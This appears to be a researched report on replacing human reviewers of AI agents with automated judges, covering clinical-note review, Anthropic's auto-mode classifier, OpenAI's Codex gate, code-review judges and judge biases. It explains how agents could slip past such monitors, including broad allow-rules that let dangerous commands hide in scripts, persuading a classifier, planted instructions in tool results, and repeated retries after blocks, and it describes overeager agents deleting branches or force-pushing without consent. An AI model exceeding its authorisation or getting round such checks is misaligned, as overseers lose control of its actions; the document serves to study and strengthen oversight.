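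People do better when checking is the task itself. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes, reports that human checking cut the rate of clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. It adds that omissions are particularly hard to spot, since the reader has to notice something that is not there. In simulations, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each note. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* found that cardiologists overseeing a model identified most of its fabrications, and that cardiologist and model together made fewer errors overall.

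Reviewers' experience also seems to matter, although the evidence is thin. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an audit of 50 drafts found one fabrication, a record of procedures that nobody had performed. Five of the six physicians who worked from that draft removed it, and the one who left it in was the least experienced.

These results come from people who had agreed to check. In the survey in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, clinicians who use such tools in daily work said they verify about 70% of the drafted content on average. Those who trusted the tools more verified less, and those who had seen errors verified more. Some may sensibly be skimming the safe passages to concentrate on the risky ones, but the survey cannot distinguish that from complacency.

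Human reviewers in these studies missed between roughly one error in eight and more than eight in ten, depending on the task, their expertise and whether they were paying attention. A judge that misses 20% of errors would do much better than someone clicking through prompts but worse than a clinician editing a note line by line. An organisation that wants to replace its reviewers therefore needs to know which of these its own reviewers resemble.

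### Changes that improve review

Telling reviewers where to look produces the clearest measured gain. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating with a traffic light. The researchers produced these ratings by averaging the assessments of three models from different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

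The trial tested both cues together, so it is unclear how much each contributed. It does show that an organisation can use automated judges to direct a person's attention without letting the judges make the decision. But a green light on a faulty recommendation could worsen the automation bias that the ratings are meant to correct.

The case for asking people to make fewer decisions is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because Anthropic's experiment didn't compare sessions with many prompts against otherwise identical sessions with few. Even if the number of prompts caused the whole decline in detection, keeping every user as fresh as at the start would raise detection only to about 17%. Removing routine prompts is still worthwhile for the time it saves, but it wouldn't make much difference to safety unless it changed how people read the remaining ones.

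The main evidence for reviewing larger units of work is the rate at which users reject plans, which measures how engaged reviewers are rather than how many problems they catch. Plans seem to help because they are short and describe the agent's intentions in terms the user can assess. A 3,000-line pull request is also a larger unit than a single command, but there is no reason to think people would review it better. Even after a user approves a plan, the agent may not follow it.

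Organisations can counter the rarity of faults directly by slipping seeded faults in among the real items. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried for the rarity effect. Only inserting short bursts in which targets were common and searchers learned whether they had been right raised detection, and it also raised false alarms. Pairing two searchers did not help, nor did forcing people to respond more slowly. The result for slower responses is discouraging for the deliberate pauses that Mitchell and colleagues recommend, though delaying a visual search is not quite the same as making someone stop before an important decision.

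Later studies of seeding have had mixed results. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports a benefit from inserting known targets, while *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that this did not improve detection over having a second person read each scan. All of this research tested people reading images, not code or commands.

Whether or not seeding makes reviewers more attentive, it lets an organisation count how many of the planted faults they catch, because it knows where it put them. Approval rates and revert rates can't show this. The planted faults need to resemble the mistakes that the organisation's agents really make, and somebody must remove any that reviewers miss before they reach a live system.

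## How an automated judge takes the reviewer's place

Claude Code's auto mode is one of the best-documented cases of an automated judge doing a human reviewer's job. Anthropic has published the order in which auto mode runs its checks, what its classifier reads and how often each stage makes mistakes. The classifier blocked far more dangerous commands than human testers did.

### From a proposed action to a verdict

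Suppose a developer asks the agent to tidy up a project. The agent reads some files, edits a few, and then proposes to delete several old branches (separate lines of work) from the company's shared server. Each action goes through the same steps:

1. Fixed rules settle the easy cases. Actions that only read files go ahead, and so do most edits inside the project folder, which the developer can inspect and undo later. Developers can add their own rules to allow a command, forbid it or require a prompt.
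2. Everything else, including most shell commands and web requests, goes to a fast filter. This is a language model that gives a one-word answer, block or allow, with instructions to err towards blocking.
3. If the filter flags the action, the same model reads the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding.
4. If the verdict is still to block, the agent receives a reason and an instruction to find a safer way forward without working around the block.
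5. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the developer for approval.

In this example, step 1 allows the reading and editing, but the deletion goes to the classifier, which should block it. The request was vague, the loss would be permanent, and the developer may have meant only the branches on their own machine. Anthropic adapted the example from its log of real incidents.

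Fixed rules that are too broad can let an agent bypass the classifier. According to Anthropic, by June 2026 about 48% of active command-line users had a rule that allowed either any shell command or any script in a language such as Python. Under such a rule, an agent could put a dangerous command inside a script and run it without the classifier checking it. Auto mode therefore suspends these rules while it is on.

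Delegation could open a similar gap. An agent can hand part of a job to a subagent, which receives its instructions as if a user had written them. The classifier checks the task before the subagent starts, to keep an agent from making its own idea look like a user's request.

### Why the agent's explanations stay out

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands. The software removes the agent's own prose and the results that its tools return.

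Anthropic removes the agent's prose from the classifier's input so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to allow an action, for instance by writing that the user implicitly approved a deletion earlier. It removes the tool results because an attacker may have planted instructions in them. If a web page contains an instruction to send passwords to an outside address and the agent follows it, the classifier receives the agent's command but not the page. It can block the command because the user never asked for it.

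Anthropic also tried other combinations of inputs. When the classifier read the agent's messages and the tool results as well, it did worse on a test set of actions that went beyond the user's request. When it read only the commands, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. The user's messages are therefore necessary, because a deletion that would be disastrous in one case may be what the user wanted in another.

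The classifier can't check where the agent got its facts. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the ID or made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation in exchange for protection against planted instructions. A separate program scans tool results before the agent reads them and adds a warning to anything suspicious.

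### What the second reading gains and loses

The error rates given earlier are for the classifier's two stages together. Anthropic also tested the fast filter alone, and ran both versions on synthetic attempts to leak data. It calls actions "overeager" when they go beyond what the user authorised.

| Stage | False alarms on 10,000 real calls | Misses on 52 real overeager actions | Misses on 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
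|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter plus reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning pass checks only the actions the filter has flagged, so it can release an action but can't block one the filter let through. It can reduce false alarms, but any dangerous action it releases adds to the misses. The figures imply it releases about 95% of the sound actions that the filter flagged and about 11% of the overeager ones.

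Whether that is a good trade depends on how rare dangerous actions are and how serious each type of error is. If ten in every 10,000 actions are overeager, the reasoning pass prevents about 810 needless blocks and lets through about one more overeager action. After a needless block, the agent usually has to retry only once, so an organisation whose agents can reach a production database might reasonably prefer the stricter filter.

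But frequent false alarms also weaken the gate, because they count towards the limit of twenty blocks. At a false-alarm rate of 8.5%, a session would reach that limit after about 235 sound actions on average, and the developer would have to approve actions manually again. At 0.4%, it would take about 5,000. Since Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they were shown, frequent returns to manual approval could reduce safety by more than the stricter filter improves it.

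The limit on blocks also matters because a blocked agent can try again. If each dangerous attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, at least one of three attempts would succeed 43% of the time, and at least one of ten would succeed 84% of the time. The 17% is a rough figure because it comes from few cases. The results are also too pessimistic, since real retries resemble one another and many are harmless alternatives, but they show why a gate should stop an agent that keeps proposing dangerous actions.

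As first described, auto mode ended the run at the limit when nobody was present to answer a prompt. According to Anthropic's product documentation, *permission modes*, the software now refuses the action but lets the agent continue. This is convenient for overnight work, but it removes the cap on further attempts in unattended sessions.

### Overestimating the user's consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might say "Clean up the PR" (pull request), and the agent might force-push, which overwrites the project's shared history. The user asked for a clean-up but didn't mention overwriting anything. In other cases, the classifier treated one earlier approval as permission for similar actions later.

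This probably explains some of the extra misses in the reasoning pass. Consent is one of the main grounds for releasing a flagged action, so a model that reasons at length about whether to release it has more chances to find something that looks like consent. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

The documentation now requires the user's approval to name the action and whatever makes it dangerous, such as the branch that a force-push would overwrite. Telling the agent "you can force-push" is not enough, and an approval covers one action unless the user says it is standing. Users can also set limits in conversation, such as "don't push", but the classifier has to find these in the transcript each time. A limit can be lost if the software drops the message that set it when condensing a long conversation, a risk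 that a fixed rule against pushing avoids.

An independent evaluation in April 2026 tested auto mode on tasks where the extent of the user's authorisation was ambiguous.

People can usually agree on whether an action is authorised when they have a written policy and the relevant evidence. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tests whether automated guardrails respect authorisation. For the paper, three annotators with security experience worked independently from a shared guideline to judge whether actions in 200 cases were lawful or forbidden, and they agreed unanimously on 186. A developer who types "clean up the PR" supplies neither a policy nor a guideline. Some of the classifier's errors may therefore come from vague requests, and organisations could reduce those errors by writing down what their agents may do.

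### Comparing real sessions

Among flagged sessions, Anthropic found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% under manual approval and 2.4% in auto mode, a gap that might indicate how much the gate helps in practice. The grading model scored each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of the harm and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant a severity score of at least 7, roughly the level of deleting rows from a production database. The gap between the modes held at every severity level Anthropic tested.

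But this gap could arise solely because the safety systems flag one mode more often than the other. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 63 of which contained serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the two modes were equally safe. Auto mode sessions could plausibly be flagged more often, because the agent works for longer and a dangerous attempt may trigger a flag even if the classifier blocks it.

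Some users also return to manual approval for sensitive work, which would raise manual approval's figure regardless of which method was safer. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer accounts that Anthropic published, includes two such users. An engineer at the business software company Gusto says he leaves auto mode when a session can change production infrastructure. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, does the same when the agent reviews a colleague's pull request.

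The tester experiment strongly suggests that auto mode is safer than manual approval for command prompts. The session data add little to that evidence, although these problems don't show that auto mode is less safe. A better comparison would randomly assign the mode for similar work and count harm in all sessions, flagged or not.

### A gate at the edge of a sandbox

OpenAI built a similar gate for Codex, its coding agent, but relies more on a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and networks the agent can reach. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe a separate agent that reviews only requests to act outside the sandbox. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. Under manual approval, each of the other 720 would have interrupted the user. The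 reviewing agent approved 713 of them and refused seven. After those refusals, the coding agent found a safer alternative in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

The reviewing agent missed 9.7% of synthetic overeager actions, a figure that is not comparable with Anthropic's 17%, which came from real sessions. In a usability test, the agent approved 99.1% of requests that users had already approved. If those users clicked through prompts as readily as Anthropic's testers did, some of the requests should have been refused, and the high approval rate may include mistakes.

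An evaluation by Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, gives some idea of how much such gates add to the underlying model's own caution. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each, with instructions hidden in material that the agent would read. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 19.03% of the attacks succeeded without a gate and 5.83% with OpenAI's gate, a reduction of about two thirds. Against the newest Claude models, 0.09% succeeded without auto mode and none with it. That is a good result for Claude, but it is almost no evidence of what auto mode adds, because so few attacks were left for it to stop. OpenAI has released a new version of its gate since the test.

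### Gates on finished code

A judge that reviews commands has to decide in seconds whether each action is acceptable. Reviewing a pull request means deciding whether the finished code is correct, which is harder, but the reviewer usually has more time and the result is easier to undo. Anthropic keeps the two decisions separate. By default, auto mode's classifier blocks the agent from merging a pull request that no human has approved.

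OpenAI reviews all its own pull requests automatically. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that they accepted more missed faults in return for fewer false alarms, because developers ignore a reviewer that wastes their time. They express the value of reporting a possible fault as

value = p × S − V − (1 − p) × F

Here p is the probability that the finding is correct, S is what a correct finding saves, V is the effort a person spends checking it, and F is the damage done by a false alarm. If a correct finding saves 60 minutes, checking takes five and a false alarm wastes another ten, the reviewer should report any finding with more than about a 21% chance of being correct. A style comment that saves two minutes is not worth reporting even if it is certainly correct, because checking it takes five.

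By the same formula, these settings would be wrong for safety-critical work. If a missed fault could cause harm equivalent to 10,000 minutes of work, the threshold drops to about 0.15%, and the reviewer should report almost every suspicion. An organisation that adopts a commercial code reviewer accepts someone else's estimate of S unless it changes the settings. OpenAI lets developers adjust the balance through written instructions.

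The reviewer comments on 36% of pull requests written entirely by OpenAI's cloud-based agent, and authors change their code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% for pull requests written by people. These rates could overstate how many comments are useful, because authors may accept some suggestions just to finish the review. The figures don't measure how many problems the reviewer misses, because they count only what it noticed. OpenAI also reports that fewer merged changes later needed a bug fix, but gives no number.

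Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes how the internet infrastructure company divides code review among up to seven specialised judges, covering areas such as security, performance and documentation. Their instructions list what to ignore as well as what to look for. A coordinating model then merges duplicate findings, discards speculative ones and checks uncertain ones against the source code.

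The coordinator follows a rubric that favours approval. A single warning in an otherwise clean change doesn't prevent approval, but several that suggest a pattern of risk do. Any critical finding blocks the merge. Two models review small changes and the full set reviews larger ones, but any change to security-sensitive files gets a full review regardless of size.

In its first 30 days, the system completed 131,246 reviews of 48,095 proposed changes. The median review took 3 minutes 39 seconds. The average review cost $1.19, or about $3.25 per change, because the system reviews most changes again after the author revises them. On speed and running cost, Cloudflare's figures support the case for judges.

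They are much weaker evidence of reliability. Engineers used an emergency override on only 0.6% of changes, which Cloudflare presents as its proudest result. But engineers have little reason to override a gate that favours approval, and those who disagree with a finding can also reply that they won't fix it. The override rate could therefore be low even with many false alarms and many missed faults. The coordinator's filtering, like auto mode's reasoning pass, may discard real faults along with spurious ones, but Cloudflare gives no figures for this.

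Cloudflare says its system does not replace human review. The judges struggle to tell whether a change suits the wider design, whether it will break other systems that depend on the code, and whether it contains faults that appear only with particular timing. In each case, the proposed change lacks some of the information needed for a verdict.

### Judges that gather evidence

A judge can get some of that missing information by looking for it. An ordinary judge bases its verdict ŷ only on what it receives:

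ŷ = J(x, C)

where x is the work and C is the accompanying instructions and material. If an agent reports that all its tests pass, such a judge can check whether the report is consistent, but not whether the tests pass.

You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, describe judges that gather evidence before ruling. The judge starts with the work and any initial context, which form its state s₀. At each step it carries out a check aₜ, such as running a test, reading a related file or searching for a source. It then adds the result oₜ to what it already has:

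sₜ₊₁ = u(sₜ, aₜ, oₜ)

An automated judge can run a sequence of checks, either fixed in advance or chosen according to earlier results. After the last check, it bases its verdict on all the evidence collected. Asking five copies of a model for a score and taking a vote doesn't count as such a sequence, because the extra calls add no new evidence.

OpenAI found that this approach clearly helped in code review. Given only the changed lines, GPT-5 found many important problems but also raised many false alarms. With access to the whole repository and the ability to run code, it caught more critical faults and raised fewer false alarms. This is better than adjusting a threshold, which usually reduces one kind of error by increasing the other. Training the model specifically for code review improved the results further.

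Letting the reviewer work for longer had a narrower benefit. Trębacz and colleagues varied its token budget on a set of known faults and found that it caught a large share of the serious ones with a small fraction of the tokens needed to write the code. Additional tokens mostly reduced false alarms. Detection fell faster with smaller budgets when a model had written the code, so limiting the budget is riskiest for model-written code, which is also the fastest-growing kind of work.

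That test included only faults that an earlier automated reviewer had found and people had confirmed. The results therefore can't show whether a larger budget would uncover faults that the earlier reviewer missed, which might be the best reason to increase the budget.

Gathering evidence does not reliably make a judge better. You and colleagues compared five judges that run extra checks with three that only reason about the text, using benchmarks in which the judge picks the better of two answers:

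| Benchmark | Best judge with checks | Other four with checks | Three that only reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 89.1% | 52.0–87.6% | 80.1–86.0% |
| RM-Bench | 83.7% | 50.2–66.9% | 70.4–73.9% |
| JudgeBench | 66.7% | 44.8–51.9% | 64.6–67.7% |

Guessing would score about 50% on JudgeBench, and four of the five judges with checks scored only slightly above that or below it. The comparison is imperfect because the judges use different underlying models and only some were specially trained for judging. The benchmarks also suit judges that only reason, because they supply both answers as text and rarely require anything beyond that text. Asking judges to determine whether an agent really updated a database would test the extra checks more fairly.

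Each check takes time and money, and delays add up when one check depends on the result of another. A judge may run the wrong test or misread the output, and its mistaken verdict may then look well supported. Running code can also have side effects, and reading files or web pages exposes the judge to planted instructions. Auto mode's classifier avoids that exposure by not reading tool results.

Anthropic has found a partial way around this last problem. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of coding sessions to see which ones the classifier missed. Anthropic responded mainly by having its software give the classifier a few specific facts, such as whether a repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work, so that the classifier doesn't have to read whole files or web pages. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the classifier then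 caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Anthropic reports that the miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

Another option is to judge a command by what it does. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) compares approval systems for coding agents in a test environment that can roll back a blocked command. There, a judge could see which files a command had deleted before deciding whether to keep the result, instead of predicting the effect from the command's text. But rollback only works for changes within the environment. It can't recall an email or a leaked password, so a judge would still have to rule on those actions before they happen.

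## Where judges err, and which errors they share with the agent

An automated judge's mistakes are partly predictable. Depending on the model, a judge may favour the second of two answers, the longer one, or the one most like its own output, and judges tend to do badly when a verdict depends on information they don't have. An organisation that relies on a judge needs to know how often the judge errs and whether it errs on the same items as the agent. A judge that catches 90% of faults in a general test may catch far fewer of a particular agent's faults if both models are prone to the same errors.

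### Position, length and tone

Zheng and colleagues described several of these biases in 2023, when using one model to grade another was still new. The judges they tested agreed well with people overall, but their verdicts also depended on the order of the answers, the length of the answers and whether the judge had written one of them.

The usual test for position bias shows a judge the same two answers twice, in opposite orders. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) ran this test on four families of open-weight models. Swapping the answers reversed 55.4% of the verdicts overall and 78.8% of those from Google's Gemma 2. A rate above 50% means that the order itself affects the verdict, because indecision alone can't produce it. If a judge picks a given answer with probability *p* wherever it appears, two independent verdicts differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which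 is never more than 50%.

Position bias varies widely among newer judges. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges and measured how far each one's choices departed from an even split between the two positions. The gap ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Frontier and reasoning models generally did better, but Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from the same family as Pro, was off by 12.5 points. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 judged pairs of answers in both orders. When the order changed its verdict, it chose whichever answer came second in 794 cases and whichever came first in one. An organisation therefore has to test the exact model it plans to use.

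An audit also has to test the judge model in the way it will run. Some audits save money by reading the verdict from the probabilities of the judge's first word, before it has written any reasoning. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, examined 924 pairs on which the judge did not open with a verdict. The shortcut gave a reversal rate of 89.7%, compared with 47.5% when the judge wrote out its answer. Reversal rates from audits that use the shortcut are best read as upper bounds.

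Position seems to matter most when the content doesn't settle the question. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), verdicts that changed with the order matched the reference answer 47–51% of the time, no better than a coin toss. Asking the judge in both orders is a useful way to find these unreliable verdicts, but it doubles the cost. A judge can also be consistently wrong, as stable verdicts matched the reference only 60–69% of the time.

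When an automated gate reads a single pull request, the judge has no second answer to compare it with, so position bias cannot arise in its simplest form. It could return if the judge has to weigh an agent's justification against a reviewer's objection. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) used models to decide legal disputes and found significant position bias in eight of the models when it reversed the order of the parties and their arguments.

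Length misleads judges because it is easier to detect than correctness and often accompanies completeness. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, cite an experiment in which long clinical answers kept their high scores even when the researchers paired them with unrelated questions. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), judges' ratings of a reply's wordiness correlated with its length at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. Using length to rate wordiness is not a mistake, but the gap suggests that judges rely more than people do on what they can count.

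A confident tone may sway a judge through a different mechanism. Developers train models partly on human preferences, which tend to reward agreement, so a model may give way to someone who insists. *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (Wang, 2026) tested a similar kind of pressure. Models acting as audit staff estimated a balance in a company's accounts, and a colleague or client then told them, without new evidence, that the estimate was too high or too low. The models revised their estimates for the partner in charge, for a peer and for a reviewer from another firm, but in most settings not for the client's finance chief. The experiment varied who was speaking but not how confidently they spoke, and it did not measure accuracy. Still, a judge that changed its verdict because a coding agent insisted its work was safe would be making a similar mistake. Someone who writes an output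 to win a judge's approval can make any of these biases worse.

### The judge's own model family

Measuring whether judges favour their own work is harder than it looks, because a strong model may prefer its own answers for the good reason that they are better. Ansari and colleagues dealt with this by holding the answer fixed and changing the judge. Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 620 clinical questions from practising physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told who wrote them. For each answer, the researchers calculated

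D = (average rank from the other seven judges) − (rank from the model that wrote it)

Rank 1 is best, so a positive D means that the author placed its own answer higher than the other judges did. D averaged 1.22 places and was positive for all eight models. It was smaller in simulated consultations, at 0.53 to 0.62. Telling the judges who had written each answer reduced the effect by only 0.09 places, and the effect persisted with or without a scoring rubric.

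Using a different model from the same company as the judge does not avoid the problem. No judge in Awuni and colleagues' study graded its own writing, yet judges from all four families supported models in their own family more than other judges did, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Familiarity probably explains this. Each word of text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to it as text from other models, and controlling for predictability reduced the family effect by 61%. This is a correlation, so it doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference.

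Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, think that much of the reported self-preference has nothing to do with authorship. They held the judge fixed and replaced its own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. A judge that favours its own answers should choose the substitute less often. Mostly, the judges chose it about as often, because they couldn't tell that either answer was wrong. Across four earlier experiments, this uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results lost statistical significance.

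Some of the effect remained. In one comparison of Qwen 2.5 models, the remaining preference was close to zero for the three smallest models but 11.9 percentage points for the 32-billion-parameter version. Roytburg and colleagues tested mostly older models, so their results don't show how much of the 1.22 places that Ansari and colleagues reported would remain.

The two designs also measure different things. A model that has learned a wrong answer will write it and then rank it highly, while judges that have learned a different answer rank it lower. Ansari and colleagues count that as self-preference, and Roytburg and colleagues would attribute much of it to the judge's inability to answer the question. The faulty item passes the gate whether the judge favors its own style or can't answer the question, but the remedy differs. A judge from another model family should help with a style preference,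 while a judge that can't answer the question will also approve other models' wrong answers.

### Missing facts and missing steps

A judge that can't look anything up has to fill gaps in the supplied material from what its model learned in training. As You and colleagues point out, that knowledge may not be enough to tell whether a dosage matches current prescribing information.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tested nine judges on free-text answers to 8,707 hard questions in 14 subjects, without giving them an answer key. Qwen 2.5 72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative, Qwen 2.5 7B, as correct. On multiple-choice versions of the same questions, the smaller model was right 41% of the time. If that figure also holds for its free-text answers, the judge passed at least 30 wrong answers for every 100 it marked,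 or about half of the 59 that were wrong. Llama 3.1 70B was right 51% of the time on multiple choice, and the same judge marked 67% of its free-text answers as correct. On the same assumption, the judge passed at least 16 wrong answers in every 100, or about a third of the wrong ones. Newer judges can answer more questions correctly, but the same problem would arise on questions they can't answer reliably.

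A judge that checks each statement can miss omissions. A handover note that leaves out a patient's allergy, for example, may contain no false statements. To detect the gap, the judge needs the original record or a list of what the note should contain. Two agents made the same omission in the anaesthetic risk assessments that Clegg and colleagues examined.

Automated tests have a similar blind spot, because they cannot catch a missed requirement that nobody wrote a test for. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measured how much this and other gaps matter in practice. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 agent-written pull requests as they normally would. The main comparison covered changes that had passed the automated tests of SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked version of SWE-bench.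 The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore treated 68% as the highest acceptance rate that good changes could achieve. Even with that adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agent-written changes that passed the tests. Agents' average scores were 24 percentage points lower by the maintainers' standard than by the tests', or 35 points lower without the adjustment.

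Maintainers rejected some of these changes for functional faults that the tests missed, such as failing to fix the problem or breaking something else, and others because the code was wordy or ignored the project's conventions. The agents had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally revise the work after feedback. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Because the automated grader was a test suite, the result doesn't directly measure an LLM judge's miss rate, but it is a good measure of how far passing an automated check can be from satisfying maintainers.

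### Agreement can hide missed faults

Developers often validate a judge by reporting how often it agrees with people. When faults are rare, agreement is as poor a guide to the miss rate as overall accuracy. Suppose three judges review the same 10,000 items, of which 100 are faulty:

| Judge | Faults missed | Sound items blocked | Agreement with correct verdicts | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
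| Passes everything | 100 | 0 | 99.0% | 0 |
| Misses half the faults and blocks 1% of sound items | 50 | 99 | 98.5% | 0.39 |
| Misses a tenth of the faults and blocks 5% of sound items | 10 | 495 | 95.0% | 0.25 |

The judge that catches the most faults has the lowest agreement. Researchers often correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side passes items. Kappa is zero for the judge that passes everything, but it is still higher for the second judge than for the third. If a missed fault could injure someone, most organisations would prefer the third judge despite its extra false alarms.

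Real reviewers also miss faults, which makes a judge's agreement with them even less informative. If a reviewer misses 86 of 100 dangerous commands and the judge misses the same 86, the two agree perfectly. A judge trained or tuned to match such a reviewer would learn to approve the commands the reviewer approved by mistake. Testing the judge on planted faults avoids this problem because the faults are known in advance.

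### When the agent and the judge fail together

A judge is valuable as a second check because a faulty item has to get past it after the agent has already gone wrong:

P(fault gets through) = P(agent errs) × P(judge misses it, given that the agent erred)

If an agent errs on 5% of items and the judge misses 10% of those errors, 0.5% of all items are faulty and get through. If the judge instead misses 60% of the errors because it shares the agent's blind spots, 3% get through. Safety engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which two checks fail for the same reason. Multiplying the agent's error rate by the judge's average miss rate gives the correct share of undetected faults only if the two fail independently. A developer who tests the judge on faults from some other source might measure a 10% miss rate and underestimate how many of the agent's errors will get through.

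Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that different models often make the same mistakes. When two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard of 71 models, against 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies.

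These figures help estimate how many faults a judge misses when it works out its own answer and compares it with the agent's. Suppose the judge would get half of the agent's failed questions wrong. If the two choose the same wrong answer on 60% of those, the judge approves 30% of the agent's errors. If they chose at random among three wrong answers, it would approve 17%. Kim and colleagues saw this pattern when they used models as answer keys. Each judge overrated models that were less accurate than itself, often most of all those from its own provider. It also underrated more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own answer was wrong.

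Goel and colleagues measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy, since two good models will agree often simply by being right. They used

κ_p = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

where c_obs is how often two models agree, weighted by the probability each gives to every option, and c_exp is how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree. A value of zero means no similarity beyond chance. The more similar a model was to the judge, the higher the judge scored it, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of that reflects real quality. With accuracy held constant, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, but remained significant for all nine. Across 130 models, the more capable ones also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers.

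Both studies used models that are now old, and Goel and colleagues acknowledge that theirs does not establish causation. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) is the best available check on whether the pattern has lasted. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judged which response was better in each of 400 pairs from RewardBench, and were right 92% of the time on average. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.20 for five small open-weight judges, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Adjusting for how difficult the small models found each pair left the correlation among the frontier judges almost unchanged. Hossain and colleagues could not identify the cause.

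A standard formula shows what such a correlation does to two checks. If they err at rates m₁ and m₂ and their errors have correlation ρ, they are both wrong at a rate of

m₁m₂ + ρ√[m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)]

If two judges each err on 8% of cases and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, both err on the same case 4.8% of the time, compared with 0.64% if their errors were independent. The ratio is 7.4, close to what Hossain and colleagues measured.

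Frontier models make far fewer mistakes as judges than small models do, even though their errors are highly correlated. Two of the small models, each wrong about a third of the time, would both be wrong on about 16% of pairs. A second frontier model would catch a smaller share of the first one's mistakes than a second small model would.

### People miss many of the same commands

Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers makes it possible to check whether people and a judge overlap too. The company published four counts, and the rest of this table and the percentages below are our own arithmetic:

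| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands overall, but only 6 of the 116 that the classifier missed, or 5%. If the two had failed independently, testers would have caught about 16. A shortfall this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. This may be because some dangerous commands look harmless to both people and models, but Anthropic does not say which commands the classifier missed.

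Requiring both the classifier and a tester to approve each command would have reduced the miss rate only from 11.0% to 10.4%. If their failures had been independent, it would have fallen to 9.5%, so the correlation between their failures accounts for only about ten of the 110 commands that got through.

Careful reviewers would catch more, but they may still miss some of the same errors as a judge. In the study by Cusacovich and colleagues, for example, family doctors often made the same mistakes as the software without having seen its suggestions. An organisation that has a person review work after a judge therefore shouldn't assume that even an attentive reviewer will catch everything the judge misses.

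### Different models, panels and tests

Using a judge from another company should reduce the preference for familiar text, but it does much less to reduce shared errors. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between frontier judges from different providers and 0.40 between three Gemini models, so a difference in provider is poor evidence that judges err independently.

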